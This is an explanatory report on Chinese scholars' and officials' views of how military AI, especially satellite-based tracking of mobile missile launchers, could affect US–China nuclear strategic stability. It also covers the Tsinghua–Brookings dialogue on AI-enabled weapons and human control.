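# Chinese scholars' and officials' views on AI and US–China strategic stability

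## Strategic stability and China's nuclear forces before military AI

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither of two nuclear powers gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more arms. Since the mid-2010s, Chinese experts have argued that American military AI could undermine it, mainly by helping the United States find and disable China's nuclear forces. Most of the argument's premises predate military AI. Chinese strategists had long worried that a small nuclear force facing a very large one might not survive a first strike, and that missile defences might intercept any missiles that did.

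### What the term covers

If two hostile states keep all their missiles in the open at known locations, whichever fires first in a crisis can destroy the other's missiles and escape retaliation. Each therefore has a reason to fire early and knows that the other does too. That reason disappears if both move their missiles onto submarines that nobody can find. The part of the definition about arms racing concerns peacetime. A state that builds interceptors gives its rival a reason to build more missiles, which in turn gives the first state a reason to build more interceptors. If extra weapons bring no advantage, neither side has a reason to start such a race.

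Li Bin (2025), an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, defines stability in nearly the same way in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. Other technical experts and military scholars such as Lu Yin share this usage. A more influential Chinese school uses the term broadly. For Men Honghua of Tongji University and many foreign policy practitioners, strategic stability means the overall steadiness of relations between states, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. Li suggests that this broad usage may explain why general topics so often turn up on the agendas of nuclear talks. Tong Zhao (2024), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese officials have been increasingly clear that the two countries should steady their political relationship before taking up nuclear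 issues.

The argument about AI mostly concerns strategic stability in the narrow sense and uses two related terms, second-strike forces and counterforce. Second-strike forces are the nuclear weapons that a country expects to survive an attack and be available for retaliation, such as missiles on a submarine at sea. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities, for example by striking a missile silo in the Gansu desert.

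American strategy has long included counterforce for "damage limitation", which means reducing the harm that an enemy's retaliation could do. US officials regard this as a rational aim for a country with the means to pursue it, and they deny that they plan to fight and win a nuclear war. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) explains that Chinese analysts infer that Washington does prepare for nuclear warfighting, based on damage limitation and an American academic debate over "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm an opponent outright.

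### A small force that hid

China decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955, after what its leaders took to be nuclear threats during the Korean War and the Taiwan Strait crises, and it tested its first device in 1964. Mao Zedong judged whether an arsenal was sufficient by the number of cities it could destroy, and in 1958 he told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Hui Zhang, 2026) argues from Chinese-language sources that China built its force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union. Once that force could hit Soviet cities, Chinese leaders judged it sufficient and stopped both expanding it and producing fissile material. China had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, by then a quasi-ally.

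China protected its nuclear weapons partly through secrecy. It did not publish how many it had, a practice that Li calls "quantitative ambiguity", so an attacker could not know how many it had to destroy and might leave some intact. As American detection improved, secrecy offered less protection, and China turned to submarines and to mobile launchers, vehicles that carry and fire a missile and survive by moving and hiding. China had only recently deployed its first road-mobile missiles of intercontinental range when *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* appeared in 2010. China also built underground facilities, which the US Defense Department numbers in the thousands, according to *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

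China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes regional depots, a hardened central depot in the Qinling mountains, and a six-stage alert sequence that runs from routine readiness to a formal launch order from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body. Such a force cannot easily launch a surprise attack, and it needs time or very good hiding places if another country launches one.

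In keeping with this posture, China has pledged since 1964 not to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances," a policy known as no first use. A country that keeps such a pledge can use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, so its deterrent depends on how much of its arsenal would survive one.

American officials doubt China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2021 that he could drive a truck through it. Cheng (2025), writing at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, concludes in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* that China still appears to follow the pledge in its doctrine and operations, but that its leaders would probably consider dropping it if they faced an existential threat. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have also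 said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces. That exception would cover a non-nuclear strike on mobile launchers that AI had helped to locate.

### Why the balance looked fragile

Chinese scholars worried that a first strike combined with missile defences could leave a small nuclear force almost unable to retaliate. In a hypothetical example, a country has 20 missiles and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, so two survive on average. If the attacker's defences then stop three out of every four missiles fired in return, the expected retaliation is 20 × 0.1 × 0.25, or half a missile. With 400 missiles and the same percentages, ten get through on average.

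The odds of a perfect first strike change even faster. If each missile's fate is independent of the others, the chance that the attack destroys all 20 is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 per cent. For 400 missiles it is practically zero. A modest gain in detection that raised the attacker's success against each missile from 90 to 95 per cent would raise the chance of destroying all 20 to 36 per cent. Assuming independence understates the risk to the defender, because an attacker that has learned to track one mobile launcher has probably learned something about tracking the rest.

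Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear adversary could not completely disarm China, because its launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas and at least some missiles would survive and fire. This is a strong argument against the more alarming versions of the Chinese position. It does not fully resolve the worry, which has always been that a first strike would destroy most of China's missiles and missile defenses would then intercept the rest.

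This is why Chinese experts have paid attention to missile defence. They objected to President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s, though mainly because it might turn space into a battlefield. The worry that missile defence could block China's retaliation took its present form in the late 1990s, when the United States turned to ground- and sea-based interceptors that would protect its own territory. As Li explains it, an American nuclear strike would destroy most of China's weapons, and a small number of interceptors could stop the very few that remained. American officials replied that the system was defensive and not directed at China. This did not reassure Chinese scholars, and it is hard to see why it should have, because their argument was about what interceptors could do after a first strike, regardless of American intentions.

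Even that reply was no longer available after President Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a plan for much larger air and missile defences, in January 2025. Guo Xiaobing, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, observed that the United States had for the first time publicly aimed strategic missile defence at peer or near-peer competitors. Li writes that, from a Chinese perspective, this amounts to publicly abandoning strategic stability.

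The plan also has many American critics. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) argues that such a system would be nearly unaffordable and could start an arms race without providing the promised protection. Lamb and Grego (2026) conclude, in the words of their title, that *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*. Doubts about whether the system would work offer Beijing only limited reassurance, because a defence far too weak to stop a full Chinese attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Chinese planners also have to build forces years in advance, before anyone knows how well the system will perform.

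Li accepts that strategic stability is possible even if China's force is much smaller, provided that the United States accepts that China can retaliate and stops trying to limit that retaliation. American strategists disagree about whether to accept this. One school does, while another holds that the United States cannot tolerate such vulnerability. The second school also fears that a China secure against nuclear attack would feel freer to use conventional force, a problem known as the stability–instability paradox. Chinese scholars therefore see American experts come to talk about stability while the American government buys weapons that, in the Chinese view, undo it.

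### The build-up

China's nuclear force is now much larger than the one Chinese scholars worried about in the 1990s. According to Zhang, China had about 290 warheads in 2019. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that it had around 600 in January 2025 and 620 in January 2026. The July 2026 estimate by Kristensen and colleagues is also about 620.

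That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda helped produce both figures. They acknowledge that they cannot reproduce the Pentagon's reported stockpile in the "low 600s" from the forces they can observe unless they assign up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of those silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images, though this does not prove that none took place.

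The American stockpile is about six times as large as China's. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) lists about 3,700 warheads in the stockpile, about 1,770 of them deployed, and another 1,342 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The gap in deployed warheads is much wider, since Kristensen and Korda think China has perhaps 34 at most with operational forces.

China has built about 350 new silos, 320 of them in three desert fields begun in 2020, and now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its reports since 2023 have omitted an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035, which would still be less than half the present American stockpile. American projections deserve some caution, because in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese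 warheads by 1994, yet the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was still in the low 200s.

Analysts disagree about why China is expanding its nuclear forces. Zhang argues that after 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as the main threat, found that American counterforce and missile defences endangered their small force, and decided the size of a new one during the military reforms of 2015–16. Zhao puts more weight on politics. In the review essay *The Bomb is Back* (2026) he calls China's nuclear restraint a myth, and Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* reports his view that the build-up came largely from a belief that perceived Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. Other analysts whom Cheng surveys point to Taiwan, where a stronger nuclear force might deter outside intervention, or to great-power status.

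The reason for China's nuclear build-up matters for what Chinese experts later wrote about AI. If China is building more weapons because it fears its force would not survive an attack, new American ways of finding launchers should lead it to expand further, and American restraint in this area might limit that growth. If Chinese leaders want a large arsenal for its political effect, they may want it regardless of how well the United States can find launchers.

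By the arithmetic above, a disarming strike against several hundred missiles is far riskier than one against 20, and Chinese leaders who are more confident in their force may be less inclined to overreact. But silos are not hidden, so their missiles survive only if there are too many to hit or if they launch before the attack lands. The Pentagon thinks China is moving towards the second approach, an "early warning counterstrike" in which it would fire on a warning from satellites and radars. In a November 2021 exercise, commanders told a Chinese missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes, and its leader immediately ordered a launch. It is not known whether the unit had a nuclear role. Kristensen and colleagues caution that none of this proves a formal change of posture, and they note that the United States and Russia keep similar arrangements and call them stabilizing.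 Still, a force that waits for warning depends on sensors and on decisions made within minutes, which China's older, tunnel-based force did not.

No treaty now caps Chinese, American or Russian strategic forces. New START, the last agreement to cap American and Russian ones, expired in February 2026. Perry World House (2026), a University of Pennsylvania institute, lists American concern about China's build-up among the main obstacles to extending it.

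### Reading Chinese sources

Chinese officials, military researchers and university scholars all write about these matters, and their words carry different weight.

On 16 June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, responded to SIPRI's latest findings. China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026) reports his reply that China adheres to no first use, keeps its capabilities at "the minimum level required for national security" and does not engage in an arms race. The November 2025 white paper on arms control contains almost the same sentences. These statements are good evidence of China's declared policy but poor evidence of its plans, because China has never defined the minimum level and has barely acknowledged the silos. The phrase was compatible with 290 warheads and is still compatible with 620.

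Researchers in the People's Liberation Army write partly for a domestic audience. Fiona Cunningham, who interviewed more than 200 people for a book on Chinese strategy, argues in ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* that any military has to teach its students and inform its own people, and recalls that at least ten years ago some Chinese bookshops sold such books openly. Changes between editions can be informative. American analysts who compared the 2017 and 2020 versions of *Science of Military Strategy*, a doctrinal textbook, found that the later one had dropped references to limits on China's nuclear forces. But Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, has pointed out that these works neither dictate nor directly reflect what the leadership thinks.

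University scholars such as Li explain their reasoning more fully than anyone else in China, and they attend dialogues where Americans can question them, but they cannot show that anyone in power agrees with them. Leveringhaus (2025) argues that the role of Chinese nuclear experts is shrinking, and Zhao writes that even many top officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy. Cheng argues, however, that because China restricts public discussion of nuclear matters, a published argument may be one the leadership at least tolerates. Zhao and Zhang publish through American outlets, outside those restrictions, and their work is more an analysis of the Chinese debate than a sample of what authors inside China are allowed to say.

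## The fear that American AI could expose China's nuclear forces, 2016 to 2026

Chinese scholars and military researchers fear that AI could expose China's mobile launchers by searching satellite images and other data far faster than human analysts can. An attacker would need to take several steps after obtaining a satellite image to disarm China, and AI helps with some of them much more than with others.

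### From satellite data to a strike

The attacker first needs data. Optical satellites photograph the ground in daylight and clear weather, radar satellites also work at night and through cloud, and other sensors pick up radio signals from launchers and their command posts. Human analysts cannot review all this data in time to act on it. An image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures to recognise launchers, can scan the images much faster and mark likely launchers.

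A launcher that the software has found may drive off an hour later. The attacker therefore has to keep watching it, or learn its movement patterns well enough to predict where it will be, and then hit it before it moves again. Missile defences would have to intercept whatever the surviving launchers fired.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman 2019) collects essays from a workshop that SIPRI co-hosted in Beijing in September 2018. Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor, applies this reasoning to China's mobile missiles. He argues that with enough data, the United States could go beyond single sightings and work out the rules by which China deploys its missiles, the routes they take and the sites they would fire from. The United States would then lose its "first-strike uncertainty", the doubt about whether it could destroy everything, on which Chinese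 deterrence rests. Li Xiang expects China to respond by raising the alert level of its nuclear weapons, after which both countries would be more inclined to strike first.

He makes a similar case about submarines. AI could help a navy sort through underwater sounds, and unmanned underwater vehicles could search at close range. But he also sees a benefit, because a navy that can recognise a nuclear-missile submarine is less likely to sink one by mistake during a conventional war.

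### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much small differences in the attacker's success rate matter. A country has 100 launchers with one missile each. The attacker destroys each launcher with probability q, and its interceptors stop half of the missiles that the survivors fire. Each launcher therefore has a 0.5(1 − q) chance of getting its missile through. If the launchers' fates are independent, the chance that no missile gets through is (1 − 0.5(1 − q))^100.

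If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that no missile arrives is 0.6 per cent, and five arrive on average. If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 98 per cent, the chance that none arrives is 37 per cent, and the average falls to one. With that increase of eight percentage points, retaliation is no longer almost certain, and an attacker might, in a desperate moment, gamble on avoiding it.

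Raising q from 0.90 to 0.98 is harder than it looks, because q is the product of the success rates of several steps. If the attacker has to find, identify, track and hit each launcher, with the same probability of success at every step, then q = 0.90 requires a success rate of 97.4 per cent per step and q = 0.98 requires about 99.5 per cent. Even with perfect image classification, an attack fails if the weapon arrives too late to hit the launcher.

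The launchers' chances of survival are also unlikely to be independent. If there is a 20 per cent chance that tracking fails everywhere at once, perhaps because the defender has found a way to fool the software, q might drop to 0.5 for every launcher. Some missiles would then almost certainly get through, so the attacker's overall chance of complete success falls from 37 per cent to about 29 per cent. The attacker also faces a one-in-five chance that about 25 missiles arrive.

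Shared failure can help the attacker as well as the defender, because when launchers survive or are destroyed together, total success and disastrous failure both become more likely. If the launchers' fates were independent at this version's average q of 0.884, the attacker's chance of complete success would be only about a quarter of one per cent. Chinese planners have reason to worry about the 29 per cent, while a sensible American president would focus on the 25 missiles.

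### Chinese writing on the subject, 2016 to 2022

Chinese interest in military AI rose sharply in 2015 and 2016. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (Zeng, 2025) traces the rise to two events abroad. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which Chinese analysts read as a plan to extend America's military lead through AI. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a top human player at the board game Go.

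*Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 58 journal articles written between 2016 and 2020 by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities. It uses a single framework to assess their arguments about AI's effect on military capabilities and strategic stability. The writers expected AI to undermine stability, both generally and between China and the United States. Their most common reasons were that it could cause miscalculation or escalation and that it could reduce a country's ability to retaliate.

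The Chinese writers CSET studied worried most about the AGM-158C Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and decision-support and training programs. They feared that such systems could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command networks or shorten its warning of an attack. None of these systems searches for missile launchers in the mountains. The CSET findings are therefore good evidence of a broad Chinese worry about AI's effect on China's ability to retaliate, but weaker evidence that launcher tracking dominated that worry. CSET itself raised launcher tracking in its advice to Washington, as an example of a system whose drawbacks American commanders should weigh before building it.

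CSET also found that the Chinese authors tended to overestimate American military AI, at times relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. It compared this with the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles. CSET judged their estimates against open-source reporting, which leaves out secret programmes, so the estimates may have been less wrong than they appeared. The finding covers the years up to 2020 and cannot show whether Chinese experts overestimate American AI in 2026. A later CSET paper, on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022, dealt mainly with the obstacles Chinese defence experts saw to their own country's military AI.

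Zeng covered a longer period and a wider subject, examining all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety of them mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The prevailing mood was anxiety about falling behind. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University wrote that a military could catch up late in mechanization or computer networks. He thought it might never catch up in "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for building AI into weapons, command and planning, because a war might not leave it enough time.

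Zeng's method favours enthusiasts, since people who doubt that AI matters seldom write about it. One exception was a 2022 article in which Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that hasty adoption would bring the Chinese military "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The 140 articles concern military AI in general and show little about what their authors thought of the survivability of China's nuclear forces.

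Cai, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, discusses this fear in the SIPRI volume. In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, she argues that AI could seriously weaken the survivability of nuclear forces by improving surveillance, automatic target recognition and the guidance of weapons in the last part of their flight. She thinks China and Russia have more to lose because they rely mainly on mobile intercontinental missiles. But she concedes that recognizing targets and combining sensor data well enough to do this remain "extremely difficult". She also thinks better tracking could build trust in peacetime by making surprise harder, though it could raise tension in a crisis. Her position is more hesitant than Li Xiang's, which came from the same workshop.

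### The argument in 2026

The fear still appears in recent work. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by researchers working with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One of them, Qi Haotian, writes that AI-enabled reconnaissance and strike systems make it more likely that the stronger country could detect and hit the other's nuclear forces. Taking away an opponent's ability to retaliate would then become "both a possibility and a temptation". The weaker country, doubting that its weapons would survive, could "in theory" face a choice between using them and losing them.

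Firing early in a crisis to escape that dilemma would break China's no-first-use pledge. China's other options are to hide its weapons better, build more of them or prepare to launch on warning of an attack, and the last two would alarm Washington. Qi recommends more no-first-use commitments, including mutual ones.

In May 2026 another Fudan scholar, Jiang, discussed the problem of entanglement in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. Entanglement means that nuclear and non-nuclear forces share satellites, networks or bases, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Jiang fears that the United States could turn a commercial satellite network such as Starlink to military use in a crisis, or even equip it with interceptors, lasers or jammers. A cyberattack on satellites or ground stations could also reach the nuclear command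 system, the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to control nuclear weapons. AI adds to the danger because automated agents can carry out cyberattacks and because an opponent can corrupt the data an AI system relies on.

On this account, China could lose its ability to retaliate even if all its launchers survived, because missile crews cannot fire if they never receive the order. Jiang also mentions American "left-of-launch" plans to disable missiles before they fly, by cyber or electronic means. His argument is weakest on Starlink, because he describes what the network might become rather than what it is known to carry. His wider point about shared networks does not depend on Starlink.

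Fairly few Chinese scholars argue in detail that American AI could expose China's nuclear forces, at least in work that reaches foreign readers, and Jiang's name recurs among them. He contributed to the SIPRI volume, and Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, relies on a 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang for the view that American AI surveillance could find China's launch sites on land and at sea.

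### Could the United States actually do it?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026), an American political scientist and former Pentagon official, gives several reasons to doubt that American AI could expose China's nuclear forces. Horowitz points out that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough to destroy it. An attacker would have to track many launchers at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the defender tried to hide them. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, a launcher that can travel at 40 kilometres an hour could move up to 20 kilometres in that time. If the terrain allowed it to go in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres.

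Roads and mountains would narrow that area, and an attacker could narrow it further by steering weapons in flight. Horowitz also notes that drones could in principle watch launchers constantly. The drones would have to get past China's air defences to operate over the Chinese interior.

Li Xiang cites a 2017 test in which University of Missouri researchers trained a program on 2,200 satellite images and had it search for Chinese surface-to-air missile sites. The program took 42 minutes to do what would have taken a person nearly 60 hours, with about 90 per cent accuracy, but it struggled with camouflaged positions. Air-defence sites are prepared positions with a recognisable layout, so the 90 per cent figure does not apply to nuclear launchers under trees or in tunnels, which are much harder to find. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2017, so the test is a poor guide to what American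 software can do now, but no software can recognise a launcher that the sensors cannot detect.

Even very accurate software produces false alarms when the objects it seeks are rare. If a program examined a million vehicle-sized objects and wrongly marked one in a thousand as launchers, it would produce about 1,000 false targets, ten times the number of launchers in the example above. Decoys would add more. An attacker can weed out false targets by comparing radar, optical and radio data, but this takes time and is harder when a decoy imitates a launcher on several sensors.

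The defender can also attack the classifier. Chinese writers covered in the CSET study worried that their own military AI would be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make software misread them. American software has the same weakness. Li Xiang proposes that China use AI to improve its camouflage and deception and to plan launcher routes around the passes of reconnaissance satellites, so better AI would also help China hide its launchers.

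Chinese experts disagree about how much American AI threatens China's nuclear forces. In a 2025 survey for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Lewis Richter describes a 2021 *PLA Daily* article that warned that drone swarms could break through air defences and destroy China's means of retaliation. He also describes a 2020 article in a Chinese international studies journal that argued that conventionally armed drones cannot destroy hardened silos, and that mountains, caves and oceans would keep launchers and submarines from being found. Horowitz also doubts that AI would make submarines easy to track, because this would take a very large number of sensors and advances in batteries and electronics as well as in AI.

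The sceptics have the stronger argument about a complete disarming strike. Such a strike would have to work almost perfectly at every step while China tried to disrupt it, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Their case is weaker against the narrower claim that AI could raise the share of China's launchers that the United States would destroy. Yuan cites the recent American and Israeli strikes on Iran, which hit much of its top leadership in the first hours, as a sign of how AI can help with fast targeting. Finding leaders is a different task from finding launchers in tunnels, but Chinese planners are unlikely to find that very reassuring.

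### When a mistaken fear still matters

Chinese leaders will act on what they believe about how vulnerable their nuclear forces are, and they cannot test that belief without a war. CNA (2023), an American defence research organisation, summarises Chinese writings as holding that if the stronger power undermines the weaker one's ability to retaliate, the weaker one must improve its own forces, even if this leads to an arms race. Such a build-up could happen even if the fear were mistaken, just as an imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union helped to justify an American build-up.

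Horowitz expects that the less confidence a country has in its second-strike forces, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear systems. On that view, even an American programme that could not find Chinese launchers might push China towards faster and more automated retaliation.

According to Hui Zhang, Chinese leaders settled the size of their new nuclear force during the reforms of 2015–16, before most of the writing on AI appeared. If so, fear of AI may have helped sustain the build-up but is very unlikely to have started it. Chinese experts have professional reasons to stress the American threat. CSET noted that they often cited the gap with the United States to justify faster spending on AI weapons at home.

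### AI in China's own nuclear command system

China's move towards launching on warning gives it a reason to want AI in its own nuclear command system. According to the Jamestown Foundation survey, Chinese authors hope AI could screen the large volume of incoming data and separate real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time. Some also expect it to draw up options for a response. Saalman found that Chinese experts were especially concerned about a "false negative", a failure to notice an incoming disarming strike. That concern favours more automation, but a system set to catch every attack will also raise more false alarms.

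In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su (2023) lists command and control, decision-making and autonomous nuclear weapons systems among Chinese military interests in AI. Interest expressed in the literature is not evidence that China has deployed AI for these purposes, and Beijing discloses almost nothing about its plans.

The first Chinese objection is that no country has a large record of real nuclear attacks from which a warning system could learn, so developers would have to train it on simulations. Another is that opponents could hack the system or feed it misleading information, and could forge video or audio of a country's leaders to deceive its intelligence services. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned in 2021 that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems too quickly for the victim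 to identify the attacker. They thought the pressure to use nuclear weapons would be greatest in a country that launches on warning.

Loss of control is a prominent theme in military writing too. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese articles, mostly by authors from the PLA and the defence industry. Almost every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to contain. Established Chinese military theory, by contrast, holds that China can control a crisis and even profit from it, and Bresnick saw no sign that official guidance was about to change.

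Few of these scholars conclude that China should keep AI out of its nuclear systems altogether. Li Xiang wants people to retain ultimate control and cites the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a watch officer's judgment prevented a catastrophe. In the 2026 CISS collection, Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and argues that the two countries should also consider AI's benefits. Xi Jinping and President Biden endorsed the principle in 2024 that a human decides on nuclear use. This leaves most of the debate unresolved, because AI could still shape the warning, the intelligence and the list of options that person relies on.

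Jiang reports that some Chinese experts give a different answer. They argue that no first use reduces the underlying problem, because a country that will fire only after a nuclear attack can use a simpler command system and take more time to check a warning. The argument is persuasive for a force that can absorb a strike and retaliate later, but it is much weaker if China comes to rely on launching its silo-based missiles before an attack lands.

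## The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue and the Fu Ying and John Allen essays, 2019 to 2026

Jiang and Sun Chenghao have presented their views on military AI to American experts as well as Chinese readers. Both take part in a Track II dialogue, a series of talks between non-officials. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run it since October 2019. Its first publication dealt with autonomous weapons and harm to civilians, and nuclear weapons became prominent only in later publications.

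### How the talks began

CISS opened in November 2018 and, according to Xiao and colleagues, does research for several Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry. Fu Ying, who chaired it when the dialogue started, is a former vice foreign minister. These ties probably give CISS experts more access to officials than most Chinese academics have, but neither Fu nor the centre speaks for the government. John Allen, then president of Brookings, is a retired Marine Corps general who commanded American and NATO-led forces in Afghanistan.

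Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled in the 2025 Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* that Brookings approached Fu after an AI session at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said that talk of an AI arms race was then common in both capitals and that the two governments hardly communicated about the subject. He hoped norms the two countries worked out would spread to others, as he thought norms against nuclear proliferation had.

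Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, paid for the talks. The first three rounds lasted a day each and took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and, because of the pandemic, online in October 2020. The teams had met 11 times by January 2025 and 14 times by June 2026.

The early rounds had four topics. Participants asked whether some targets or regions should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, and how human oversight could keep the use of force proportionate and prevent escalation. They also discussed limits on training data, including a possible agreement not to corrupt another country's data in ways that would make its weapons mistake civilian targets for military ones. The fourth topic was what the two countries should do to build international norms.

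Before the early meetings, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these memos were among the most useful results of the dialogue. If American planners believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand the technology's flaws, they will expect China to rush unsafe systems into service and be tempted to do the same. A competent Chinese memo on those flaws gives American planners less reason to rush. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution later wrote crisis scenarios that hid which country's system had malfunctioned, so that neither team had to defend its own side.

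### The essays of December 2020

The teams kept their discussions confidential until December 2020, when the magazine *Noema* published *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). It consists of separate essays by Fu and Allen, so a proposal in one does not commit the other author.

Fu first considers calls for a total ban on weapons that identify and kill people autonomously. She thinks countries would struggle to agree on a ban and that negotiations would drag on, while the pace of AI development makes its military use "all but inevitable". She would instead require AI-enabled weapons to comply with existing international law and have countries work together to prevent accidents and misuse.

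This is a reasonable case against waiting for a total ban, but it does not rule out narrower ones, and Fu supports some herself. She wants countries to prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". She does not say how to identify them, and a strict reading could cover nearly every decision-support system in use.

The first technical risk Fu describes is that an AI-enabled weapon may strike beyond its intended target, which could kill civilians and provoke a wider conflict. The second is that biased training data can produce bad recommendations, and an opponent could contaminate the data so that a reconnaissance system gives false reports and commanders move their forces in response. Fu calls cooperation between people and machines the "ultimate challenge", because machines lack common sense and a human feeling for responsibility, and people cannot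 easily see how machines reach their conclusions.

The Chinese team proposed grading weapons by five levels of autonomy: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The labels resemble those engineers use for self-driving cars. Governments could then set different rules for different levels, for instance by requiring a person to approve each attack above a certain level. But Fu does not define the boundaries between levels. It is unclear, for example, whether a weapon that finds its own targets, waits for permission to fire and then steers itself to the target would be "conditionally" or "highly" automated. Governments would also need to know what a weapon's software does, which they cannot learn by looking at the weapon.

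Allen focuses on what the two teams agreed on. Both worried that machine-learning systems often fail in unexpected ways, and both wanted more testing and more research on AI whose decisions people can understand. They also worried that the speed of these systems could escalate a conflict and that armed groups could obtain the systems. They agreed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should follow international law, particularly the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm proportionate. They also agreed that the weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the talks should continue.

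Allen does not list the five levels among the points of agreement, so they remained a Chinese proposal. His phrase "oversight or control" covers both control, in which a person decides whether the weapon fires, and oversight, in which a person may only watch and step in if something goes wrong.

Allen argues that restraint is easiest before armed forces have built a technology into their plans. In 2020, he described most AI-enabled weapons as still immature. Armed forces have since used AI in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, so by his reasoning, limits are now harder to agree on.

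Neither essay discusses the survival of second-strike forces. Fu does not mention nuclear weapons, and Allen mentions them only when he compares an AI race with the Cold War build-up. The legal rules that both rely on would do little to protect China's nuclear forces, because a missile launcher in a remote valley is a military target that an attacker could use AI to find and destroy without harming civilians. The essays show what worried the two teams about AI-enabled weapons in general, but they are not evidence of the Chinese fear of a disarming strike.

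By spring 2024 the teams had discussed nuclear use directly. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists another shared understanding, that humans must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Two glossaries

The teams found early on that they used the same words for different things, so they decided to each write a glossary and compare the two. An earlier joint glossary of nuclear terms encouraged the Chinese side. According to Xiao Qian, the five nuclear powers recognised by treaty had published it in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

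Brookings (2024) released the American glossary on 30 August 2024, added nine terms on 15 March 2025 and added one more on 20 January 2026. The nine terms came out of the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025. According to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 terms there and each then defined nine. Neither glossary has official standing, although the Americans took many definitions from government documents.

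In the American glossary, "meaningful human control" means that operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough about the target and the setting to act lawfully, and that designers and trainers have made sure the weapon can be controlled. The glossary also quotes the Pentagon's looser rule, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

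Chinese participants put more emphasis on what counts as human control. Fu wants countries to set a threshold for human involvement based on the level of automation. Sun, in a joint paper with American participants, adds that the person's control must be demonstrable, because in many systems the person gives formal approval but has little chance to intervene. Dong Ting of CISS said in the 2025 webinar that comparing definitions of "meaningful human control" had shown how technological traditions and security cultures shape each side's understanding.

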